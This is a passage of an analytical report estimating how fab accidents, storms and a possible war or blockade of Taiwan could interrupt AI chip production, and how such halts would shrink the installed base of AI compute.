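The two curves are close for the first two months and then diverge. At 1.4 events a year, the heavy tail implies an interruption of more than a year about once in 12 years, and the thin tail once in 3,500 years. Asahi Kasei's fire alone makes the thin tail hard to believe. But the heavy tail is a power law fitted partly to the two longest cases, and it can't hold for arbitrarily long interruptions, because a company that has lost a fab will eventually build another or give up.

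A mixture of three kinds of interruption is a better description than either curve, since the cause of the delay changes with the damage.

The mildest interruptions last hours or days, while engineers wait for power, inspect machines and recalibrate them. After the January 2025 earthquake, fabs in Tainan began to resume work the same morning, according to I-Connect007's *Taiwan Earthquake Shows Shows Minimal Impact on Wafer Fabs* (2025). Halts in Kumamoto in 2026 were also mostly for inspection, Yu (2026) reported in *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages*.

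The 1999 Taiwan earthquake is one of the few disruptions with a day-by-day record. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on day 3 and full power on day 5. Its wafer production was at 20% on day 5 and 90% on day 8. If output was close to zero until day 5 and then rose at a constant rate, TSMC lost a little over six days of production in the first eight, not counting scrapped wafers.

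The second timescale is the cycle time, which is how long a fab takes to finish a wafer. A fab that scraps its unfinished wafers may restart within a week but deliver little for months. Korean reporters put the usual cycle time at four to five months (Kwon and Hwang, 2026, *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*), somewhat longer than the three to four months that the layer count suggests. Engineers may also need a full cycle to confirm that the yield has not fallen.

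Newer processes may take longer to restart. Faruqui, an industry expert quoted in Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (2026), estimates that a seven-day strike would delay full production by two weeks at a 28-nanometre fab but by four to six weeks at a 3-nanometre one. TSMC's 3-nanometre fab was running fully two days after a stoppage in January 2025, but that stoppage lasted only hours. A week-long strike would leave wafers waiting well past the time limits between process steps.

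The third scale is the time needed to replace machines or a building, which ranges from about three months, as at Naka after the 2021 fire, to several years for a new fab. No leading fab has had to do this, so there is no record of how long it would take in the case that matters most.

Because of the mixture, the longer an interruption has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. A fab that is still down after two days may only be waiting for inspections, but one still down after three months has probably lost equipment and can be expected to stay down for many more months. An exponential curve cannot produce this pattern, because under it the expected remaining time is always 43 days.

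### What supply-chain experts reported

For a comparison from outside the chip industry, the consulting firm McKinsey asked 35 experts how often disruptions of different lengths occur (McKinsey Global Institute, *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains*, 2020). The last column below is one divided by the interval between disruptions.

| Length of disruption | Average interval | Events per year |
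|---|---|---|
| 1–2 weeks | 2.0 years | 0.50 |
| 2–4 weeks | 2.8 years | 0.36 |
| 1–2 months | 3.7 years | 0.27 |
| More than 2 months | 4.9 years | 0.20 |

McKinsey's accounts of these figures conflict. Its report describes disruptions of "a month or longer" as happening every 3.7 years, which would mean that the third row includes the longer disruptions in the fourth. But one of its lead researchers and a colleague later described the rows as separate classes, with disruptions of one to two months happening every 3.7 years and longer ones every five years or so (Lund and George, 2020, *Why investing in supply chain resilience pays off*).

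If the duration classes are separate, disruptions of a month or longer happen 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47 times a year, or once every 2.1 years. If they are nested, so that each class includes all longer disruptions, the rate is 0.27 a year. The chart labels its third class "1–2 months", which suggests the classes are separate, but the report describes them as nested several times.

The record of chip plants is not enough to determine whether the nested or the separate reading is correct. Of the plants that were down for at least a week, 42% were still down after 60 days, which is close to the 41% implied by the nested reading and far above the 15% implied by the separate reading. But the record omits many short halts, which inflates the 42%.

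Chip plants worldwide had 0.55 month-long halts a year between them. This is close to McKinsey's 0.47, but the two numbers measure different things. McKinsey describes its figure in one place as the experience of an industry and in another as that of "an average large company". If it applies to one company, an industry of ten equally exposed companies would have three to five month-long disruptions a year.

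The experts in the survey worked in cars, pharmaceuticals, aerospace and consumer electronics, not chipmaking. Companies in these industries buy from thousands of suppliers, and any supplier of an essential part can stop production, so they have more ways to fail than a fab does. On the other hand, their assembly lines restart more easily, because a half-built car doesn't spoil while it waits. McKinsey published the study in August 2020, when the pandemic may have made long disruptions easier to remember.

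The interviews are better evidence that long disruptions are common than of their exact rate. The institute also cites figures from the supply-chain firm Resilinc, which found that the five most disruptive events of 2018 affected more than 2,000 sites and that factories took 22 to 29 weeks to recover. Because these were the year's worst events, they are weak evidence about typical ones, but recoveries of five months or more in a single year do not fit a thin-tailed distribution with a median of 30 days.

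### Disaster databases and storms

Byrne's main project was an index of disruption risk for the electronics industry from 2000 onwards. It weights each economy's record of disasters and political instability by that economy's share of the value added at each stage of production. By December 2024 he had finished the weights for chip production, other components and final assembly, but not for mining, wafer production or chip testing.

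Such an index works well for comparing countries and years, but less well for counting halts at fabs. Its disaster records come from EM-DAT, a Belgian database that includes an event if it kills ten people, affects a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Five of the 15 halts since 2016 probably wouldn't qualify, as their causes were a computer virus, a bad batch of photoresist, a 13-minute power cut, contaminated materials and a lightning strike. The database also includes many floods that didn't affect any chip plant.

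*A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) has a larger catalogue, of 250 past events that affected chip supply, but it doesn't provide rates either. Experts and a language model gave each event a duration in months and scores for magnitude, likelihood and relevance. The likelihood scores are judgements on a scale from 0 to 1, not frequencies.

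Their formula also gives duration little weight. It divides the number of months by 60, caps the result at 1 and averages it with the other three scores, so lengthening a halt from one month to three raises the average by less than 0.01. That may be reasonable for ranking risks, which was their purpose, but for a buyer with a few weeks of stock, that difference matters most.

McKinsey Global Institute's *Could climate become the weak link in your supply chain?* estimates that hurricanes strong enough to disrupt chip suppliers in the western Pacific will become two to four times more likely by 2040. It describes such a storm as a once-in-100-years event today, so the annual chance would rise from 1% to between 2% and 4%.

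When the hazard rate changes, one adds up the yearly rates before applying the Poisson formula:

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

The chance of at least one such storm at a given place between 2027 and 2040 is 13% if the annual rate stays at its 2020 level of 1%. The chance is 21% if the rate rises in a straight line from 2020 to reach 2% in 2040, and 35% if it reaches 4%.

The chance of a long halt is smaller than these chances of a storm. None of the 18 recorded events was a typhoon, although typhoons hit Taiwan regularly. McKinsey presents its example of a five-month halt as hypothetical. It also estimates that making a plant disaster-proof adds about 2% to the cost of the building, or $20 million for an average one, a small expense for a company that builds fabs worth tens of billions. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one in ten of these storms would cause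 a long halt, the risk in 2040 would be 0.2% to 0.4% a year, well within the range already given for large losses.

### Why the rates could be wrong

Small halts are certainly undercounted here, and a second list gives an idea of how many are missing. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) includes four accidents at chip plants in 2020 and 2021, if the Texas freeze is counted once. The 15 events counted here include three of them but not the fourth, a power cut at an older TSMC fab that affected 30,000 to 40,000 wafers.

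If the count includes three quarters of all events, the true number since 2016 is about 15 / 0.75 = 20, or 1.8 a year. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but journalists repeatedly cover the same famous accidents, so both lists probably miss the same obscure ones, which would make the true rate higher than 1.8 a year.

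News reports describe other missing events. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona* reports that a power cut at the gas supplier Linde stopped TSMC's American fab for several hours. TSMC did not disclose whether it scrapped any wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Northern Taiwan power outage causes small impact on Micron and Nanya fabs* describes two more, including a one-hour power cut at a Micron plant in 2020.

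Even a well-covered event can be hard to measure. For the January 2025 earthquake, *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* (Tom's Hardware) gives 10,000 to 20,000 affected wafers, less than a third of the later estimate in the Taiwanese press. TSMC was making about 37,000 wafers a day, so it lost between a quarter of a day and a day and a half of output, depending on the estimate.

Undercounting small halts barely affects the estimated risk to AI. Even if day-long halts were five times as common as reported, no month-long loss of world AI chip output could have gone unnoticed. A fire at a supplier can also be too small to matter. An October 2026 fire at Episil-Precision, a Taiwanese firm that grows thin crystal layers on wafers, affected less than 10% of the firm's capacity, and the firm expected to restart within two weeks (Huang, 2026, *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of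 capacity*).

A more serious objection is that accidents come in clusters, which the Poisson model rules out. An earthquake struck only a few days after Micron's 2020 power cut. In 2021 the Naka fire broke out while Samsung's Texas plant was still recovering from the freeze.

Overlaps like these are fairly likely to happen by chance. With 0.55 month-long halts a year and an assumed average length of 60 days, there is about a 9% chance that another halt starts during any given one. Among six halts, the chance of at least one overlap is around 40%. The yearly counts since 2016 range from zero in 2017 and 2023 to three in 2022, and vary slightly less than they would in a Poisson process.

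Plant stoppages cluster because one cause can stop many plants. The 1999 earthquake hit a science park with 28 fabs. Counting events by cause keeps this clustering out of the frequency estimate, but the size of each event must then account for it, and that can range from one production line to a whole region. An estimate for the world's AI chips therefore has to treat the plants in Tainan as a single unit rather than multiply their individual risks together.

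The hazard may also have changed. Production has become more concentrated, so a halt of the same length now does more damage worldwide. Byrne measures concentration in final electronics assembly with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each economy's percentage share. The index rose from 1,276 in 2000 to 2,305 in 2020, equivalent to a shift from about eight equal-sized economies to just over four. TSMC's growing share of contract chipmaking also suggests greater concentration.

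When production is more concentrated, a shorter halt can cause a large loss. A site that makes 20% of the world's AI chips has to stop for 150 days for the world to lose a month of output, but a site that makes two thirds has to stop for only 45. On the survival curve, 20% of halts last at least 150 days and 30% last at least 45. The same accident is therefore about one and a half times as likely to cause a loss that large if the site makes two thirds of the chips instead of 20%.

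Better buildings and procedures reduce the risk. Hutcheson argues in *Taiwan's Earthquake* that disasters could have major effects decades ago but that the industry has since learned to limit them. TrendForce estimates, as reported in Electronics360's *Roundup* (2024), that shaking reached level 4 at most contract fabs in April 2024 and that the fabs' protection can reduce the effect by one or two levels.

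None of the six plants that stopped before 2018 is known to have recovered within two weeks, while at least six of the 16 that have stopped since then recovered within one week. Some of that difference must come from better reporting of short stops, since records of a three-day stop in 2005 would be hard to find today. Spare capacity also helped plants recover. Evertiq reported that older fabs were running at 50 to 80% of capacity after the 2024 earthquake and quickly made up their losses. However, the advanced fabs that make AI chips are now full.

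Hardening has probably reduced losses from moderate earthquakes by more than concentration has raised them, at least at TSMC. A violent earthquake beneath Tainan would probably cause greater losses now than in the past, because nobody has tested the buildings against one and far more of the world's AI chips now depend on them. The industry was less concentrated for most of the long quiet period since 1989, which is a good reason to prefer a figure of about 1% a year over the 0.1% suggested by the experience of ordinary fabs.

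## A war or blockade of Taiwan, which the record does not contain

The working estimate of a 1% annual risk of a large loss of AI chips leaves out war over Taiwan, because the record contains no example. Wars have hit chipmakers' suppliers, in Mariupol in 2022 and at Ras Laffan in 2026, but nobody has attacked or blockaded a leading fab.

No halt since 1999 came from a war over Taiwan, but such a war could cause the loss of more AI chips than all the recorded accidents combined. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so war could account for most of the total expected loss even if it is unlikely. An estimate based only on accidents would then leave out the largest part of that total. Because the record contains no such war, its probability has to be estimated from other evidence.

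The claim that war could dominate the risk is weak because it depends on the probability of war, which is missing from the record. If that probability were one in a million a year, accidents would matter more.

### How likely a conflict is

Past wars give only a loose starting point for estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan. The standard academic list of wars between states has 95 entries from 1816 to 2007, about one every two years. Spread evenly over today's nearly 20,000 pairs of states, that rate gives each pair about a 1 in 40,000 chance of war each year. But most pairs have nothing to fight over, while China claims Taiwan as its territory.

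China's own history is a closer comparison. It fought over Taiwan's outlying islands in the 1950s but has not attacked the main island in the 77 years since the People's Republic was founded. With no events in 77 years, the Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 0.5/77, or 0.65% a year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.9%. For most of that time China lacked the ships to invade, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence about the current risk. Counting only the past ten years, when an invasion has been at least conceivable, raises the estimate to 5% a year. The choice of period changes the estimate almost eightfold, and the data cannot show which period is right.

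Forecasting platforms ask about specific events and dates. By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on Metaculus, a site that scores its users for accuracy. They put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market that uses play money, stood at 35% in April 2026. In November 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the consensus probability that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months at 1%. China did none of these in that period.

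Forecasts of a blockade are higher. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gave a 40% chance of one before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*, a real-money market, gave 7% in June 2026.

The table converts each probability p into an annual rate by reversing the Poisson formula:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

Here t is the time to the deadline in years. A 10% chance over the 2.1 years from November 2025 to the end of 2027 gives an annual rate of −ln(0.9)/2.1, or 5%.

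| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack | Six months | 1% | 2% |
| casens, on Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold | Apr 2026 | Invasion | Before 2030 | 35% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | 13% |
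| Polymarket | Jun 2026 | Blockade | End of 2026 | 7% | 13% |

The blockade forecasts deserve less weight than the others. Metaculus showed the same 40% and 70%, from the same 90 people, in June and November 2025, so few of them can have updated their answers. Polymarket counts any closure of Taiwan's main ports or airports by force or threat for at least 24 hours as a blockade. A large military exercise might meet that definition while costing chipmakers almost nothing. Traders had also staked only $22,619 on the question, so few people had reason to correct a wrong price.

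The invasion forecasts also disagree. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an AI forum, quotes a Manifold price of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027, more than double the Metaculus figure for the same deadline. The writer thinks 22% is a bit high and has bet accordingly. The Metaculus figure seems more reliable, since a Manifold trader who thinks the price is too high must tie up a stake for years to profit.

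*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In it, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% in the previous survey and 50% in the one before. The 70% is the share of respondents who expected an attempt, not the probability of one. If all 447 had put the chance at 55%, they could all have agreed with the statement, giving a result of 100%. The rise over two years is more informative than the level.

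*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 American specialists in December 2025. Of these, 41% thought the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, 24% thought it was lower and the rest saw no change. Experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations put the chance of a cross-strait crisis in 2026 at 50% or more. But Nation Thailand's *Global flashpoints* describes that item as Chinese pressure that sets off a severe crisis involving the United States, which could happen without any loss of wafer production.

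American officials give no numerical estimates of the risk, but they have become less worried. Late in 2025 the Pentagon believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. By March, US intelligence agencies had concluded that China had no current plan to invade in 2027, Reuters (2026) reported. In October, officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They said a corruption purge had slowed the army's preparations and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become tense if the governing party, which rejects unification, wins again.

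In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) likewise calls the 2027 countdown a mirage. The date refers to military readiness, but commentators have often treated it as a schedule.

Specialists disagree about how much the purge of China's military leaders affects the risk of an attack. It has left two active members on the country's top military commission, which used to have seven. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, a brief for an Estonian defence institute, thinks an attack is unlikely under such a reduced command, and that the army has not adopted the joint training a blockade or landing would need. But Hõbepappel also says that Xi Jinping, China's leader, may have removed the top general for opposing an early attack. Only 13% of the specialists whom Lin and colleagues surveyed thought the purges would stop China from using significant force within two years.

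Warnings that give a date for an invasion of Taiwan have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several, including a US admiral's estimate that an invasion could come as early as 2022 or 2023. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years and gave the same warning in 2023. This record is a reason to discount the next confident prediction, though many years without an invasion would also be expected if the risk were a few per cent a year.

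A reasonable working estimate for the risk of a war that reaches Taiwan's fabs is 2% a year, averaged over the next decade, but lower in 2027 and higher from 2028. A blockade that lasts at least a month without a war adds 1% a year. The combined risk is 3% a year, or a 26% chance of one or the other within ten years. These are judgements, and any figure for war between 0.5% and 5% a year would be defensible.

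### What would stop

A blockade could halt chip exports before it halted chip production. After an ordinary fab accident, chips already in packaging and assembly keep AI companies supplied for a few months. Most advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan, so a blockade would trap many of those chips on the island. Finished chips are light and usually travel by air, so they might still get out unless the blockade also closed the airports.

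China might give little warning of a blockade. US and Taiwanese military officials say it could impose one within "a matter of hours", according to USCC's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress. The commission also describes sabotage of undersea cables. Cutting enough of them would slow the transfer of chip designs to TSMC and the remote support that equipment makers give TSMC's engineers.

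Electricity would probably run short before chemicals did. Taiwan's natural gas stocks would last a couple of weeks, though its coal would last longer. TSMC uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, so the government would have to choose between running the fabs and supplying everyone else.

Even a short blockade could cost several months of chips. In a hypothetical case, a blockade lasts 60 days, and the fabs run normally for the first 14 and stop for the other 46. Engineers scrap every wafer in process, and the fabs then run at half speed for 30 days. With a cycle time of 100 days, the formula for lost output gives:

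46 + 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 100 = 161 days

If the scrapped wafers were halfway through production on average, the fabs would eventually recover about 50 of those days, leaving a loss of 111 days. With enough warning, engineers could save some wafers by pausing them between time-critical steps.

An invasion could destroy the fabs, or leave them standing without the people and supplies to run them. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason examined what Taiwan might do to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands. They doubt that a threat to blow up the fabs would deter China, which cares more about Taiwan than about chips, and they think demolition would damage Taiwanese morale and weaken America's reason to fight. Quiet sabotage, for instance of the masks that carry chip patterns, seems more credible to them. They think an evacuation of key engineers is unlikely, because someone would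 have to pick the right people in the middle of a war.

Captured fabs would probably not run for long. Yadav and Reason point out that advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without technicians, and ASML would be unlikely to send any. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly concludes that the main effect of a war would be to cut everyone off from Taiwan's output.

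A halt in Taiwan would also hold up memory made in South Korea, because SK Hynix's newest HBM stacks contain dies from TSMC.

### How long replacement would take

Estimates of the recovery time differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate from one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from a 2022 discussion that world processor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The first figure is the time needed to make chips as good as TSMC's, and the second is the time needed to make as many as before.

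AI companies could not simply move their orders to another chipmaker. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which argues for subsidies to American fabs, notes that logic chips from one maker do not directly replace another's. Allowing for redesign, a full production cycle and packaging, the first replacement processors could appear after roughly 20 months. That estimate may be too cautious about the quality of the alternatives, since Samsung and Intel already make 2-nanometre chips.

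Volume is the harder problem, because Samsung's contract business is less than a tenth the size of TSMC's. Customers already want more leading-edge wafers than TSMC can make (Bajarin, 2026, *The GPU Tsunami*), so spare capacity elsewhere would not fill the gap. TSMC's processes in Kumamoto are too old for leading AI processors. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with state funding, aims to begin mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027, but it has never run a fab at scale.

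TSMC's fabs in Arizona are the best reason to doubt the 15-year estimate, which dates from before they opened. They already make 4-nanometre chips, and their engineers would keep working if Taiwan were cut off. However, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) explains that chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and expects no meaningful American independence before 2030. TSMC has promised $165 billion of investment in the United States, but Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* reports estimates that this would move only about 15% of production by 2030.

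That share allows a rough calculation of the recovery. Suppose fabs outside Taiwan make 15% of the world's AI processors when Taiwan's output stops, and then increase their output by a constant percentage each year. The growth rates below are invented.

| Annual growth outside Taiwan | Years to regain the old level | Lost output, in years of normal production |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 2.6 |
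| 100% | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A recovery in 20 months would require output to more than triple every year. A 15-year recovery would mean growth of only 13% a year, which seems too slow when buyers would pay almost any price. About three to eight years is more plausible. ASML's order backlog and the time it takes to build a fab make growth of 100% a year hard to reach at the start, and missing packaging lines could push the starting share well below 15%.

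Two things could speed up the recovery for AI in particular. Other chipmakers could get ASML's machines sooner because none would go to Taiwan, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining advanced wafers. But a war would damage the economy that pays for data centres. A paper by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats cites a study which found that losing Taiwan's chips alone would push the United States into an "immediate Great Depression".

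Losing Taiwan's chips would not clearly favour either the United States or China, since both depend on them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep its lead in compute because it would still have TSMC's Arizona fabs and Intel, and would stop selling chips to China. The outcome would depend on whether American or Chinese production grew faster. China's fabs are less advanced, but a war would disrupt them less unless they were bombed.

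### Whether AI changes the chance of war

Taiwan's chip industry has long been called a "silicon shield" because an attack would also deprive China of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls are weakening the shield, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if TSMC stopped production. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might also see an attack on Taiwan as a way to cut off the chips behind that lead.

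Diversification could temporarily increase the incentive to attack or blockade Taiwan. Once factories in Arizona can supply American companies without Taiwan, cutting off the island will do less damage to the United States, so a government that wanted to do that damage would have a reason to act before then.

The same article gives reasons for doubt. Beijing sees Taiwan more as a political question than a technological one, and China's economy is fragile. Its leaders may also think claims about human-level AI are exaggerated, since Chinese companies have concentrated on putting AI to practical use. Selling China more advanced chips would again give it something to lose in a conflict over Taiwan, but would also give it more compute.

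There is little evidence so far that AI has affected Beijing's plans. The American officials who spoke to Reuters in October 2026 attributed the timing to military readiness and elections, and the report does not mention AI. AI probably has little effect on the risk of war today, but that effect could grow quickly if Chinese leaders changed their minds about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues nearly the opposite, that war may come before either government cares much about AI. The post criticizes AI forecasts for either ignoring a conflict or treating it as a response to AI. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, for example, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because of America's lead in compute. The argument is stronger if powerful AI arrives in the 2030s, because that leaves more years for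 an unrelated war to break out. One of the scenario's forecasters commented that the post misrepresented the group's timelines, and the post now says only that some of them expect superhuman AI after 2030.

Both arguments can be right, because a risk that exists for political reasons can also rise with AI. If, to use invented numbers, the rate of war is 2% a year and AI rivalry doubles it for five years, the chance of war in that period rises from 9.5% to 18%. The extra risk would fall in the years when AI was advancing fastest, so a forecaster who treated the dates of war and of powerful AI as independent would get both the size and the timing of the risk wrong.

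### War compared with accidents

The table puts war and accidents on the same scale. The 1% for a large accident is the estimate from past halts, and the rates for blockade and war are the judgements given above. The loss from a blockade comes from the 60-day example, and the loss from war comes from the 50% growth case. The other inputs are invented.

| Event | Chance per year | Days of AI chip output lost | Expected loss, days per year |
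|---|---|---|---|
| Small halt at an AI fab | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Large accident | 1% | 90 | 0.9 |
| Blockade of 60 days | 1% | 111 | 1.1 |
| War that destroys Taiwan's fabs | 2% | 940 | 18.8 |

War accounts for 88% of the expected loss of 21.3 days a year, and accidents of both sizes account for 1.4 days. Even if the probability of war were only 0.15% a year, or about one war in 670 years, war would still account for as many lost days as accidents. The lowest estimate of the probability of war based on China's history is more than four times that.

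The weakest assumption is that every war destroys the fabs. If only one war in four did so and the others did not reduce output, a war probability of 0.6% a year, close to that lowest estimate, would give the same expected loss as accidents. Changing the other inputs matters less. With a 0.5% annual chance of war and the fastest recovery in the earlier table, the expected loss is still 2.8 days a year, twice the loss from accidents.

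## From lost chips to lost compute

If a fab stops for a month, AI developers still run their models on chips that arrived earlier, so they do not lose a month of compute. The halt cuts off new additions to the installed base, meaning all AI chips in working order, but the base shrinks only as fast as old chips fail or their owners switch them off.

The damage therefore depends on how fast the installed base would have grown without the halt. If it normally grew by 3% a year, a three-month halt would leave it less than 1% short. The installed base of AI chips more than doubles every year, so the same halt would leave it at least a fifth short.

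### The installed base

The best public estimates of AI chip sales come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers them from company accounts and analyst reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One seventh-generation Google TPU counts as about 2.3 units.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, after the stock tripled during the year. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running at the end of the year, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or in half-finished data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that some chips also wait for electricity.

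Sales growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. A trend fitted to sales since 2022 gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of six to eight months (Epoch AI). Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Part of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026 (Epoch AI).

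At the slower pace, total sales will reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million running. Google's TPU shipments fit that estimate. They came to about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier.

### How long chips last

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, 84% of all chips ever sold are less than two years old and only 1% are more than five, so retirements barely affect the total in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals for this reason. During a halt, though, no new chips replace those that fail, so the failure rate matters if the halt is long.

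The highest estimate comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year. It bases this on the Titan supercomputer in Tennessee, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on the same machine. In the best-cooled part of Titan, over 95% of GPUs survived three years, whereas a steady loss of 30% a year would have left about 40%. Goedecke chose that part to separate the chips' lifespan from the effects of poor cooling, so the figure overstates survival across Titan as a whole.

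Other evidence suggests that AI chips have long lives. Goedecke traces the popular claim that they last "three years at most" to an anonymous source quoted on social media. In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

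Chips also fail temporarily. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an American supercomputer, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% more machines than their work requires to cover failures. If chip supply stopped, operators would also have to use those spares to replace chips that had failed permanently.

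Owners may scrap a working chip because it is no longer profitable to run. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. The big technology companies write off their chips over five or six years. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry thinks this is too slow and will hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated.

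That argument matters for investors, but it applies less during a halt. Owners scrap old chips mostly because better ones compete for the same customers and electricity. If better chips stopped arriving, old ones would earn more and stay in use longer. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 on strong demand alone.

A one-year halt in deliveries would shrink the installed base by about 2% if every chip failed at age five, by 10% if every chip failed at age three, and by 26% at *GATE*'s failure rate. The evidence on lifetimes puts the true figure much nearer to 2% than to 26%.

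### The size of the shortfall

Ignoring failures, the installed base grows as:

S(t) = S₀ × e^(gt)

Here S₀ is the stock today, t is time, and g is the growth rate, which equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time. If deliveries stop for a time D, the stock stays at S₀ while the trend climbs to S₀ × e^(gD). When deliveries resume, the stock is short by:

shortfall = 1 − e^(−gD)

With a doubling time of seven months, g is 0.099 a month. A total halt of three months then gives gD = 0.297 and leaves the installed base 26% smaller than it would have been. With a nine-month doubling time, it is 21% smaller. Including chip failures at a rate δ means replacing g with g + δ. A failure rate of 3% a year adds less than one percentage point to the 26%, and *GATE*'s rate of 30% a year adds five.

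What happens next depends on whether chipmakers kept adding capacity during the halt. If they did, deliveries resume at the rate they would have reached anyway. The missing chips are then a fixed number in a growing total, so their share falls:

shortfall after a further time T = (1 − e^(−gD)) × e^(−gT)

If the installed base doubles every seven months, then one year after a three-month halt it is 8% below its trend, or about 25 days behind. If capacity did not grow during the halt, deliveries resume at their old rate, and the installed base stays 26% below its trend, or three months behind, for as long as the trend lasts.

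The table assumes that capacity kept growing.

| Length of halt | Short at resumption, 7-month doubling | Short at resumption, 9-month doubling | Short a year later, 7-month doubling | Short a year later, 9-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% | 14% | 15% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% | 21% | 24% |

A year after the halt, the doubling time makes little difference, because faster growth opens a larger gap but also closes it sooner.

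After a fire or an earthquake, capacity would probably keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that even a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, so the lines due to open during a three-month halt are already under construction, and builders at undamaged sites could continue working. The lasting lag is more likely if the new lines are at the damaged site, or if the chipmaker diverts engineers and machines from the new lines to repair the old ones.

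A war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would be worse than either case. If deliveries fell to 15% of their old rate and then grew by 50% a year, as in the earlier example, the installed base would grow by about 17% in the first year, before subtracting failed chips. If it had doubled every nine months as expected, it would have grown by about 150%, so it would end the year at less than half its expected size. At *GATE*'s failure rate, it would shrink.

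Counting arithmetic operations may understate the loss. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to autumn 2026, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. If all of the growth in agent capacity came from new chips, a three-month halt would leave that capacity 32% below what it would otherwise have been. Some of the growth probably came from better software, which developers could keep improving without new chips.

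### The delay before data centres notice

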